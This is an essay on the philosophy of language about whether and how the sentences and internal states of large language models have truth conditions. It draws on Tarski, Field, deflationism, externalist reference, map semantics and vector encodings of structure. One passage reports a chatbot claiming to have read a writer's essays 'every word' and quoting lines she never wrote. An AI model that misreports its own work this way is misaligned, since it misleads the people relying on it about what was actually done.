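# Truth conditions for the assertions of learned models that have no explicit logical structure

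## What makes an assertion true, and what job does logical structure do?

The truth condition of a statement is what the world must be like for the statement to be true. Since the 1930s logicians have known how to work out truth conditions for the sentences of a formal language from what each name stands for, which things each predicate holds of, and how words such as "not" and "every" combine these parts. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also produces sentences, and many of them look like factual assertions. But internally the model consists of numbers, with no list of names or predicates and no rules of grammar that anyone wrote down, so the logicians' method has no obvious starting point. It is therefore unclear what makes a model's assertion true or false, what could make its internal states about something, and how an outsider could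 check.

### Truth-bearers, truth conditions, truth values and evidence

A truth-bearer is something that is true or false. Philosophers have taken beliefs, sentences, and propositions to be truth-bearers, where propositions are the abstract contents that sentences of different languages can share. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, applies "true" to sentences because he finds this most convenient, and leaves room to extend the notion to other things later. This choice makes truth relative to a language, since the same string of letters can be a true sentence in one language and false or meaningless in another. Even within one language, speakers can use the same sentence to say different things. Field (1972), in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, gives the example "John takes grass", which one speaker uses to say that John Smith smokes marijuana and another to say that John Jones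 steals lawn material. Field therefore applies "true" to particular occasions of utterance.

A statement's truth value is true, false or, on some accounts, a degree of truth or "neither", depending on how the world is. One can know a statement's truth condition without knowing its truth value. For example, everyone who reads English knows what it would take for "The number of people in Riga's central market at noon on 1 March 1950 was even" to be true, but presumably nobody will ever know whether it was.

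Evidence is whatever gives someone a reason to accept a statement. In another of Field's examples, a friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow. The listener knows that the friend can recognise snow and has no motive to lie, so he concludes that the report is probably true, and from that he infers that there was snow in Alabama. The friend's honesty and eyesight are evidence for the report, but the snow makes it true. If the friend had driven past a film set covered in foam instead, the listener's evidence would have been just as good, but the report would have been false. In mathematics, it can be proved that truth differs from even the best possible evidence. Tarski notes that in formal theories above a quite elementary level, every provable sentence is true, but some true sentences have no proof.

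### Computing truth from parts

Tarski began with a test that any definition of truth should pass. It must imply, for each sentence of the language, an equivalence of this kind:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The quotation marks matter because the left side names the sentence, while the right side uses it. The general pattern, "X is true if and only if p", is called the T-schema, and its instances are called T-sentences. Each T-sentence explains what it is for one sentence to be true. For a language with finitely many sentences, a list of T-sentences is enough to define truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* recounts that Tarski once gave such a definition. Most languages have infinitely many sentences, so the definition has to generate the T-sentences from a finite set of rules.

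The natural idea is to compute the truth of a long sentence from the truth of shorter ones. It works for "and" and "not" and breaks down at "every". Take away "for every x" from "for every x, x is white", and what remains is "x is white", which is neither true nor false because x stands for nothing in particular. Tarski's way round this was to define a different relation first. Satisfaction holds between objects and an expression that is true of them: snow satisfies "x is white". To keep track of several variables at once, logicians speak of an assignment, which gives each variable an object. For a small language with some names and the single predicate "is in", the rules are these, adapted from the clauses in Field and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

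- A name denotes its object under every assignment. A variable denotes whatever object the assignment gives it.
- An assignment satisfies "s is in t" if and only if the thing that s denotes is in the thing that t denotes.
- An assignment satisfies "not F" if and only if it does not satisfy F.
- An assignment satisfies "F and G" if and only if it satisfies F and satisfies G.
- An assignment satisfies "for every x, F" if and only if F is satisfied however one changes the object given to x, leaving the other variables alone. For "for some x, F", one such change is enough.
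- A sentence, which has no variables left open, is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it.

Suppose the world contains four things: Riga, Tallinn, Latvia and Estonia. Each has its usual name. The relation "is in" holds of only two of their sixteen ordered pairs, (Riga, Latvia) and (Tallinn, Estonia).

In "Riga is in Latvia", the names denote Riga and Latvia, and the pair (Riga, Latvia) is one of the two pairs that stand in the relation. The sentence has no variables, so this holds under every assignment, and the sentence is therefore true. Its negation, "not: Riga is in Latvia", is false by the clause for "not".

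"Everything is in something" takes more steps to evaluate. It means "for every x, for some y, x is in y". When x is Riga, y can be Latvia, and when x is Tallinn, y can be Estonia. When x is Latvia, the candidate pairs are (Latvia, Riga), (Latvia, Tallinn), (Latvia, Latvia) and (Latvia, Estonia), and none of them stands in the relation. One such failure is enough to make the sentence false. If the domain had also contained Europe, there would have been a y for Latvia but none for Europe, so the computation also needs the range of "everything" as an input.

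The calculations used the pairs only at the last step. The clauses alone give the truth condition, which is that "Riga is in Latvia" is true if and only if Riga is in Latvia. The pairs describe the facts in the little world, and we need them to get from the truth condition to the truth value.

Logical structure lets half a dozen rules give the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences. The rules work only if we know how the language builds its sentences from their parts. Tarski therefore required a language with an exactly specified structure, in which one can state which terms are primitive, how to introduce new ones and which expressions count as sentences. He thought the problem of defining truth has a rigorous solution only for such languages. For English or Polish, one can at best approximate a solution by replacing the language, or the part of interest, with a formal one that differs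 from it as little as possible.

Tarski was also cautious because a language in which we can discuss the truth of its own sentences lets us say "this sentence is not true", which is true if and only if it is not true. To avoid the contradiction, he defined truth for one language (the object language) inside a richer one (the metalanguage), a division that English doesn't have.

### What the base clauses leave out

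The clause for names doesn't explain why "Riga" denotes Riga. Field objects that Tarski just lists what each name denotes. Under Tarski's theory, an English name N denotes an object a just in case a is France and N is "France", or a is Germany and N is "Germany", and so on for every name in the vocabulary. Tarski treats predicates the same way.

Field compares this with chemistry. The valence of an element is a whole number that roughly predicts which other elements it will combine with, and in what proportions. A late nineteenth-century chemist could have "defined" valence by listing the elements with their numbers: potassium +1, sulphur −2 and so on. The list would have been correct but would have explained nothing. Scientists explained valence early in the twentieth century by tracing it to the physical structure of atoms. Field remarks that if a correct list were enough, even witchcraft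 could be made scientifically respectable by listing the pairs of witch and victim, provided that witches cast only finitely many spells.

Field thinks Tarski achieved something substantial by reducing the truth of whole sentences to the semantic properties of their smallest parts, but left those properties unexplained. Field prefers a version of the definition that explicitly uses the word "denotes". That version works even when many people are called John, and it doesn't have to be rewritten when new names are added to the language. It still needs an account of how a name gets attached to its bearer. For this, Field looked to causal theories of the kind Saul Kripke was then developing, which are one family among several theories of reference.

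The complaint is motivated by physicalism, the doctrine that facts of every sort, including facts about meaning, have a physical explanation. Historians dispute whether Tarski was a physicalist in Field's sense. The point about lists holds either way, at least for anyone who wants to know why a word is about one thing and not another.

### The deflationary reply

Some philosophers deny that truth calls for any explanation of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, revised June 2026), deflationists hold that the instances of the T-schema, or of a close relative, cover everything significant about truth. On their view, calling "snow is white" true amounts to saying that snow is white, and true statements share no underlying nature. Political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and physics explains why the earth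 revolves around the sun, but nothing further accounts for the truth of both.

Deflationists say that the word "true" is useful mainly for generalising. Somebody who trusts Smith completely but cannot recite all of Smith's statements can say "everything Smith says is true". Without the word, they would need an endless series of conditionals: if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs; if Smith says that time flies, then time flies; and so on.

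Paul Horwich, a leading deflationist, gives reference and satisfaction the same minimal treatment as truth. On his view, the sort of list that Field had dismissed is all the theory one needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski was not a deflationist, because he used the schema to test definitions of truth and left open the possibility that there was more to say. By 1994 Field had changed his mind and was defending a deflationary view of his own.

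Field had anticipated this reply in his earlier work. He pointed out that "valence" and "gene" were clear words long before anyone had traced them to physics, and that their clarity did not show that they fitted into a physical picture of the world. A related objection is that truth helps explain success. Mary wants to get to a party, believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and arrives, it seems, because her belief is true. Deflationists can rephrase this single case without the word "true" by saying that she believed the party was there, and it was. Critics such as Philip Kitcher answer that this misses the pattern when success is systematic, as when a traveller keeps finding her way because she has a good map, and the dispute remains open.

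How much this matters for language models depends on whether the truth-bearer is a sentence or an internal state. When a model prints "Riga is in Latvia", an English reader can take the sentence as ordinary English and apply the T-schema without a theory of reference. The sentence is true if and only if Riga is in Latvia. But the right-hand side of the schema has to be a sentence that the reader already understands, so it cannot be a list of several thousand numbers from inside the model. A deflationist who wants to call an internal state true must first find a sentence that translates it, and the T-schema does not help with the translation.

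### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each input token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A series of layers then transforms these vectors, and each layer can bring in information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input. The weights are the numbers that determine how the layers transform one activation into the next, and they stay the same for every input.

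Developers find the weights by training. They run the model over enormous quantities of text, compare its prediction for each next token with the token that actually came, and adjust the weights slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. Further rounds usually follow, in which they reward useful answers or successfully completed tasks. To produce text, the model turns its last activation into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

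P(next token is v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. The program picks a token in accordance with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs again.

Given "Riga is in", a model may well put most of its probability on "Latvia", but it does so without the explicit parts that Tarski's definition of truth needs. Its vocabulary has one or two tokens for the letters of "Riga", each with a vector, but no entry pairs them with a city. The network also doesn't come with a set of pairs for "is in". "Not" is another token with its own vector, and no written rule says that negating a sentence reverses its truth value. "Everything" has no domain to range over. Most basically, nobody has specified which activations, if any, count as sentences, and a logician has to settle that before applying any clause of the definition.

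Next-token probabilities cannot be used as truth values. "Latvia", "Europe" and "the" can all begin true continuations of "Riga is in", so the probability is divided among them, and a probability of 0.6 for "Latvia" does not make "Riga is in Latvia" 60 per cent true. If the preceding text is the monologue of a character who gets everything wrong, the most probable token may make the sentence false.

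Something in the network may still play the role of Tarski's inputs. A pocket calculator's states stand for numbers even though it contains no written axioms of arithmetic. However, engineers chose which state should stand for which number, whereas nobody chose an activation to stand for Riga. A researcher could draw up a list that pairs activations with cities, but Field's complaint would apply fully to that list, and many rival lists might fit the model's behaviour equally well.

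### Three questions about a model's assertion

Discussions of truth in language models tend to mix up three questions:

1. What makes the output sentence true? The truth-bearer is the sentence on the screen.
2. What does the internal state represent? Here the candidate truth-bearer is an activation, or a pattern across several.
3. What does the model itself treat as true? This concerns the use the network makes of its states, such as which claims it relies on when it answers other questions or makes plans. The phrase is shorthand for that use, and leaves open whether the model has beliefs in the way people do.

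The answers can differ in a single exchange. Suppose a user asks a model to play a schoolboy who is hopeless at geography, and the model writes "Tallinn is in Latvia". The sentence is false, and a map is enough to show that. An internal activation may nonetheless represent Tallinn as being in Estonia. If so, that state is accurate, but establishing this would take a theory of representation as well as a map. If the user then ends the game and asks for a railway route to Tallinn, and the model plans a journey to Estonia, that is some evidence that the model treats "Tallinn is in Estonia" as true. A model can also treat a falsehood as true, for instance because much of its training text contained the same mistake. In that case its output may match its internal state and still be false.

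### Three senses of "grounding"

Work on all of these questions uses the word "grounding", but in different senses. Referential grounding is the connection that makes a representation be about a particular thing in the world. It would make an activation be about the city of Riga, rather than about the word "Riga" or nothing. Field found that Tarski's base clauses leave this connection unexplained.

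Engineers more often use "grounded" to mean that a document supports the answer. A developer gives the model a passage and wants the passage to support every claim in the answer. Such an answer can repeat the passage's errors. If the passage places Tallinn in Latvia, the answer "Tallinn is in Latvia" is grounded in the document but false.

Logicians, and computer scientists who combine logic with neural networks, use "grounding" to mean assigning values to symbols. Pairing the four names with the four places was grounding in this sense. The values need not be places or anything else in the world. One could assign 1 to "Riga", 2 to "Latvia" and the relation "is less than" to "is in". "Riga is in Latvia" would then be true because 1 is less than 2, regardless of where Riga is.

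## Do a model's sentences take their truth conditions from the language they are written in?

The T-schema gives the truth condition of a model's "Riga is in Latvia" only if the sentence has its usual English meaning. The simplest view, which might be called the borrowing answer, is that it does. On this view, a model's output gets its truth condition from the language it is written in, so we can identify that condition without examining the network's activations.

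Most chatbot users, and many critics of chatbots, assume that a model's sentences take their truth conditions from the language they are written in. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss an exchange in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. Its replies included a claim to be reading "every word" and quotations of lines she had never written, but it had not retrieved the essays. Calling those replies false presupposes that they have truth conditions, since a meaningless string cannot be false. Stone and Stojnić therefore treat meaningfulness as a minimal requirement, which a false, flattering or harmful sentence can meet. They set aside the harder question of whether the chatbot itself means anything by the sentence.

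Still, people see faces in clouds too. That readers treat the outputs as true or false does not prove that they are right to.

### Reference through a word's history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Some ants crawling in the sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same words in a text message. Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but the ants have said nothing. The question is whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the ants' trail.

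Luke's word "Peano" can refer to Peano even if Luke knows nothing substantive about him. Suppose the only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano is the false one he repeated. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, yet his message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. Externalists, who hold that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head, explain this by the history of the word. On Saul Kripke's picture, somebody names a thing, later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones, and Luke's "Peano" refers to the man who was first given the name. Deference to experts can also determine what a word refers to. People who cannot tell elms from beeches still say something false when they call an elm a beech, because they use the words for whatever the experts use them for.

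A common complaint about language models is that they have only ever received text. No model has tasted an apple, and the arrangement of symbols does not determine what the symbols are about. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people wrote the training text using words with histories, and those histories fix what the words refer to even if the reader has no access to them. Luke refers to Peano without access to the history of the name. So if a model belongs to the community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to him too, even though it has no experience of him.

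Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive argument that models belong to a linguistic community. In favour, they note that models use words in ordinary ways and that a system trained on text can learn the inferences that connect one word with another. They find it harder to say whether models have the intentions that reference may require. Reference cannot require an intention to pick out whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke would then have referred to Gödel, and he didn't. It might require only an implicit intention to use the word as one's community does. Children meet this condition and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

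They end with Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learned to converse through a text screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, which is good evidence that someone isolated from the world can still refer to things in it. But Izzy is human and presumably has intentions, so we can't tell from this case whether something without intentions could do the same.

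### An output that is not ordinary speech

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a system whose output is a bare number. Lucie applies for a mortgage, and her bank refuses because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains that its programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, repeatedly adjusting its weights to bring its outputs closer to the scores human credit assessors had given. With different training data, the same program could have estimated people's political affiliation instead, so the architecture alone does not make "550" about credit.

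Cappelen and Dever also look to causal history, but they think existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to human beings. They drop the requirement that the producer have intentions or beliefs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) quotes a version in which a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training. This could cover outputs that belong to no conversation, an advantage over an account that depends on whether the system has joined a community of speakers. But somebody has to say which of the many causes of an output is dominant.

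### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both forms of externalism. They argue that an expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs, and that language models have none. If they are right, "Riga is in Latvia" has no meaning when a language model produces it, and so, like the ants' trail, it is not true.

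Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their argument that meaning needs intentions with ambiguity. Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that the thing is an animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention, not her audience's interpretation, determines the meaning. They think the speaker's intention also determines the comparison in "Malik is quite tall". If Malik is a five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres, the sentence is true when the comparison is with other five-year-olds and false when it is with people in general.

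These examples show at most that intentions choose between meanings the words already have. To extend the point to every output, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to tie an utterance to one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and they hold that the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. The intention can be implicit, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

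Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that programs split a model's text into tokens by frequency, without regard to meaning, that "bat" receives the same vector in a text about caves and a text about cricket, and that training rewards the prediction of tokens. They also note that engineers use the same kind of network on images, brain scans and proteins, so they doubt that anything in the network represents the fact that its inputs are language, let alone what those inputs mean.

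The observation about "bat" is true only of the vector the network starts with. In later layers, the activation at "bat" will generally differ depending on whether the word follows "vampire" or "cricket". That difference does not by itself amount to an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the later vectors also admit many interpretations. But then their claim depends on a theory of what internal states represent, which the facts about tokens do not provide.

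The case for requiring intentions also has a gap. Sita's example shows that a speaker's intention can override the audience's interpretation, but not what happens when the speaker has no such intention. To argue against Mandelkern and Linzen, Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite Kripke's claim that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference. Someone who decides to call a pet aardvark "Napoleon", for example, is no longer using the name to refer to the emperor. But in that case a contrary intention breaks the chain, and the dispute is over whether the chain also breaks when there is no intention at all.

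Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how chatbots can be useful even if their outputs mean nothing. Readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them. If a reader asks whether any mammals can fly and the reply uses the word "bat", the reader takes the word to mean the animal, because only then is the reply relevant and informative. So for most plain sentences, Hattiangadi and Schoubye and those who think the outputs have meaning will assign the same truth condition and reach the same verdict when they check it. They disagree about whether the output itself has that truth condition or the reader only pretends that it does.

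### Which premise the replies reject

Several replies accept that models lack the relevant intentions but deny that meaning needs them. Stone and Stojnić, for example, think that social conventions and mechanical processing already explain much of human language, and that even people sometimes produce words that depart from what they had in mind. Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, also rejects the premise that meaning needs intentions, as the title indicates. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that models have the right sort of mental states, but holds that they can still use language meaningfully. He relies on theories of meaning for public language, including Gareth Evans's account of name-using practices and Ruth Millikan's teleosemantic account, on which a word's meaning depends on its function.

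Nuhu Osman Attah's *Do language models lack communicative intentions?* (2025) argues against the other premise. Attah thinks that people deny communicative intentions to models because they assume Paul Grice's demanding account, on which a speaker intends the audience to form a belief, intends them to recognise this intention, and intends the recognition to be part of why they form the belief. Attah thinks the evidence about human language counts against this account, and sees no good reason without it to suppose that models lack communicative intentions. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, cites Attah in connection with small children. A two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie successfully communicates, though she can hardly have intentions about whether other people recognise her intentions. This counts against Grice's account as a theory of all language use, but less against Hattiangadi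 and Schoubye, who require only implicit attitudes that a two-year-old may well have.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye group Pepp with those who think the outputs have a derived meaning, like that of a photocopy. They reply that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a photograph of the ants' trail means no more than the trail. A language model recombines its material, so those who hold this view have to explain how the meaning survives. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics as ours. Training a model on those texts would produce the same weights and outputs as training it on ours. They conclude that the outputs depend on the statistics and not on whether anyone can understand the text.

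An externalist can accept the result of this experiment. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where people just like us use "water" for a different liquid, and concluded that their word refers to that liquid even though nothing they know about it distinguishes it from our water. By the same reasoning, identical models could print identical strings with different truth conditions, one in English and the other in English*. The example is therefore an objection to views that locate an output's truth condition in the weights, and the borrowing answer is not such a view.

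Those who think that the outputs have meaning disagree about where it comes from. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue that models use names and words for kinds of thing with their usual reference. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial, and Koch has since defended it in a reply to the alternative that Green took from J. L. Austin. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that chains of communication connect a model's names to people, and traces the truth values of the outputs to the designers' intentions instead. This account works well for a railway sign that displays delays, because engineers decided which message should express which data. Stone and Stojnić doubt that it carries over to chatbots, because no designer decided what "those pieces" should refer to in a conversation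 with Guinzburg.

### What is compatible with what

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the literature into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text (a car is a vehicle), from referential semantics, which connects words with the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics? | Referential semantics? |
|---|---|---|
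| 1. All syntax | No | No |
| 2. Inference only | Yes | No |
| 3. Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because relations among internal states match relations among things |
| 4. Chains of use | Yes | Yes, because the model takes part in chains of communication |
| 5. Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback |

Søgaard places John Searle in position 1 and places Mandelkern and Linzen, along with Cappelen and Dever, in position 4. He rejects position 5 by imagining a model so good at dialogue that further training on feedback changes none of its parameters. On position 5, the words of the resulting chatbot would refer and those of the original model would not, although the two are identical, and whether a later copy's words referred would depend on which of the two it descended from. Søgaard finds this absurd, but an externalist might not, because externalists already accept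 that physically identical marks can differ in meaning. Søgaard combines positions 3 and 4. For example, internal structure may fix the reference of colour words, while chains of use fix the reference of proper names.

Søgaard uses "having semantics" for outputting meaningful words, having meaningful internal states and understanding words. If we separate these, we can hold that a model's sentences get their truth conditions through chains of use, whether its activations represent the world very well or not at all. This somewhat weakens two of his objections to position 4. He imagines a model that completes "Benny slams the" with "door" only because it associates Benny with doors, and another that has learned only that capital letters often follow full stops. If links to human text were enough, he argues, both would understand language. But a sentence can be true or false even if whoever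 produces it doesn't understand it, as when a pupil recites a sentence without following it.

The model that has learned only about capital letters is a problem for the borrowing answer, even for outputs. If it emitted random letters for centuries and one day printed "Riga is in Latvia", that sentence would be as accidental as the ants' trail. The borrowing answer therefore needs some causal connection from people's use of the words to their appearance in the output. Ordinary training provides this connection for a competent model, though nobody has said exactly how much of a connection is enough.

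### Four test cases

In English, "Riga" names both the capital of Latvia and a town in Monroe County, New York. Suppose a user asks about places near Rochester and the model replies "Riga is in Monroe County". The reply seems to be about the town, and true. Choosing the referent by frequency in the training data gives the wrong result, since the Latvian city is presumably the main source of what the model has absorbed about "Riga". Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this objection against Cappelen and Dever with the example of a chatbot that tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. On the view they criticize, the sentence would be about a famous boxer if he were the dominant source of the name. The borrowing answer does better if the conversation determines which of the meanings allowed by English applies. But if a model writes "John Smith owned a boat" with nothing before it, there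 is no conversation to determine which John Smith is meant, and the sentence has no single truth condition.

For "It is late", English provides only a rule, roughly that the sentence is true if the relevant time is late by the relevant standard. The occasion has to provide the time and the standard. If the user has just written that it is two in the morning and her exam starts at nine, the conversation provides both. When they discuss "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye make an exception for an output that is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt", and this exception covers a great deal of what a model writes in a chat. Without such context, nothing determines whether the sentence concerns the clock at the data centre, the clock on the user's wall or some deadline. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are then right that there is no fact about what the output means, but it doesn't follow that the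 same is true of "Riga is in Latvia".

A term that the model coins has no history of use to give it a meaning, but a definition in ordinary English can supply one. Suppose the model defines a "portling" as a city that is its country's largest port but not its capital. "Rotterdam is a portling" is then true, because it abbreviates a true English sentence. If the model writes "Riga has strong vellance" and never explains "vellance", the T-schema does not help, because nobody understands its right-hand side. If users later adopted the word for something, their use would give it a meaning from then on. Whether a model could attach a name to a new thing by itself, as in Kripke's initial naming, depends on how the dispute about intentions is resolved.

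SmartCredit's output "550" is not a sentence, so someone has to supply one before asking whether the output is true. "Lucie's credit score is 550" is trivially true if her credit score is whatever number SmartCredit produces. "A human assessor would have given Lucie 550" fits the training history. "Lucie is very likely to default" is closer to what the bank cares about. These sentences can differ in truth value. If the old assessors were systematically too harsh on people like Lucie, SmartCredit might match their scores perfectly and still be wrong about her risk. Causal history narrows the subject to credit, but it includes both the assessors' judgements and the borrowers' finances, and it doesn't determine which of them the score is about. The bank could settle this by stating what the score means, and the truth condition would then come from the bank's convention.

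### What the borrowing answer leaves open

If a model's sentences take their truth conditions from the public language they are written in, then its plain sentences have truth conditions, and so do many context-dependent ones when the conversation fills the gaps. This does not settle the content of the activations that produced them. Ruyant argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions that its makers constructed, and does not directly represent the world by linguistic means. One could accept this and still maintain that a model's output "Riga is in Latvia" is about Riga.

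A sentence's truth condition also doesn't explain why the model produced the sentence. When ChatGPT claimed to be reading Guinzburg's essays, its sentence had a clear truth condition and was false. It would have been false whether the model had an internal state that accurately registered the missing text, a state that misrepresented it, or no relevant state at all. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know whether the model misled them or merely produced a plausible continuation.

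### Truth conditions without a speaker

A sentence can also have a truth condition without anyone asserting it. "The enemy is at the gate" is false when an actor says it on stage, but the actor has not lied or made a mistake. Asserting something, in the full sense, means putting it forward as true and being answerable for it. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar distinction when they ask whether a model's words refer and leave aside whether the model itself refers.

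Tiehen argues that language models cannot perform speech acts, including assertions. On his view, speech acts require intentions about other people's minds, understanding minds means understanding causes, and language models cannot learn causal relations. The last step is an empirical claim, so experiments on newer models could refute it.

Leighton reaches a similar verdict by distinguishing responding to norms from owning them. A chatbot responds to norms when it corrects itself after a challenge or offers a reason. Owning a claim means treating it as one's own commitment, recognising that contrary evidence makes one mistaken, and accepting blame. He describes a model that reasons its way to one answer to a dilemma and then, after a reset, to the opposite answer, with no pressure to reconcile the two. He calls such outputs "commitment-apt", meaning that they can function as claims in a discussion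 although the model has not committed itself to anything.

Engineers could give a system a memory of its earlier statements and a routine for correcting them. Leighton replies that retrieving a statement is different from owning it, and that current models lack a reflexive awareness of their own claims. That makes his position harder to test, since better record-keeping would not count as evidence against it. His practical conclusion, that responsibility for the outputs falls on the people who develop, deploy and rely on the system, doesn't depend on the point about awareness. If a bank's chatbot gives a customer the wrong interest rate, the sentence is false by the ordinary standards of English, and the bank has to answer for it.

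## Can something that is not built like a sentence be true or false?

We can judge the interest rate that a chatbot prints by the ordinary standards of English, but those standards don't apply to the activations that produced it, which nobody designed to have subjects and predicates. The activations might still be right or wrong, since maps and pictures can be right or wrong without having subjects or predicates. A street map is wrong, for example, if it shows the railway station on the opposite bank of the river from the real one.

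### How a map can be wrong

Philosophers often describe maps as accurate rather than true. A map's accuracy condition is what the world must be like for the map to be accurate, so it corresponds to a sentence's truth condition. But accuracy comes in degrees, and the degree depends on how one measures it. Suppose one map places each of three cities a kilometre off, and another places two of them exactly and the third 90 kilometres off. The first map is better by average error (1 kilometre against 30), but the second is better by the number of cities placed exactly (two against none).

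A map also shows many facts at once. A cartographer who draws Riga and Tallinn shows that Tallinn is further north and how far apart they are. But an ordinary map has no way to deny a single fact or leave it open. Someone can say that Riga is not in Estonia without saying where it is, but anyone who draws Riga on a map has to draw it somewhere.

### A map with three markers

The philosophers Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi showed that maps can have a semantics much like Tarski's. Here is a simplified version for a map of the Baltic states on which a dot marks a capital city. The scale and orientation give a function f, which takes each point on the paper to a place on the ground. The legend pairs the dot with the property of being a capital. If we treat cities as points, the rules are:

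- A dot at point p is correct if and only if f(p) is a capital.
- A blank at point p is correct if and only if f(p) is not a capital.
- The map is true if and only if every point on it is correct.

Suppose the map has dots at the points for Tallinn, Riga and Kaunas. The first two dots are correct. The third is incorrect because Kaunas is not a capital, and the blank at the point for Vilnius is incorrect because Vilnius is a capital. The one misplaced dot has therefore produced two errors, and the map is false.

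The sentence "Tallinn is a capital, Riga is a capital and Kaunas is a capital" contains one error, and deleting the last clause makes it true. Erasing the dot at Kaunas does not make the map true, because the blank at Vilnius is still wrong. Casati and Varzi regarded placing a marker as a kind of predication, like saying that Riga is a capital. Michael Rescorla disagrees, because calling Riga a capital doesn't imply that other places are not capitals. Elisabeth Camp also thinks that maps differ from sentences, because they combine their parts through spatial arrangement. Someone who sides with Casati and Varzi could treat the map as the sentence above plus "and nowhere else here is a capital". The extended sentence is true in the same cases as the map, so the dispute is about how the map is put together, not about its truth condition.

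Maps also combine a few parts into endlessly many wholes, which is the feature that makes Tarski's method powerful. *Interpreting Images*, a chapter of a book on depiction, argues that anyone who understands one chess diagram of an endgame with a pawn and two kings can understand every such diagram, because the parts are the same. Something can therefore be true or false, and have its truth computed from its parts, without being built like a sentence. But computing a map's truth requires f and the legend, which a cartographer supplies. Nobody supplies them for an activation, and whether a match in structure could take their place is a question for theories of content.

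### The case for sentence-like thought

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that minds need sentence-like representations. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity and explained it by supposing that both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, just as the sentences do. If a neural network represented each thought with a separate pattern that had no meaningful parts, it would be an accident that it could represent both. If its patterns did have recurring parts in the right arrangements, the network would only be a way of building a sentence-like system out of artificial neurons.

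Paul Smolensky replied with a method for storing structure in a vector. Each part of a structure has a role, such as lover or beloved, and a filler, such as Ann or Bob. The vector for the whole is a sum of products:

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

Here f_i is the vector for a filler, r_i is the vector for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in the first by every number in the second. Let Ann be (1, 2), Bob (3, 1), lover (1, 0) and beloved (0, 1). For "Ann loves Bob", T is a two-by-two array whose columns are (1, 2) and (3, 1). For "Bob loves Ann", the columns are swapped. Adding the vectors for Ann and Bob would give (4, 3) for both sentences, so the sum would not show who loves whom. Multiplying T by the vector for a role recovers its filler, so a network can compute who the lover is.

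The parts are easy to see in T when there are only two roles, at right angles to each other, but in general every number in T may mix contributions from several parts. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that such parts exist only in the mathematician's description, and that only the whole vector can cause anything. Experimenters can partly test this objection in a trained network by changing a supposed part and seeing whether the output changes accordingly.

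In *Truth and Meaning*, Cummins (2002) objects to a different argument that thought is built like sentences, on the grounds that it settles a psychological question by adopting a theory of language. The argument starts from Donald Davidson's proposal that a Tarskian truth definition can serve as a theory of meaning for a language. If a word's meaning is its satisfaction condition, and understanding the word requires an internal state with the same meaning, then internal states must have satisfaction conditions too. This makes it tempting to conclude that they are built like sentences.

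On his own view, understanding "elevator" takes some knowledge of elevators. Someone sent to milk a cow needs to know what cows look like and where the udder is, and an internal word for cows doesn't contain that information. Such bodies of knowledge don't combine by Tarski's clauses. Combining a theory of stripes with a theory of fish does not produce a theory of striped fish, and negating a theory of fish does not describe the things that are not fish.

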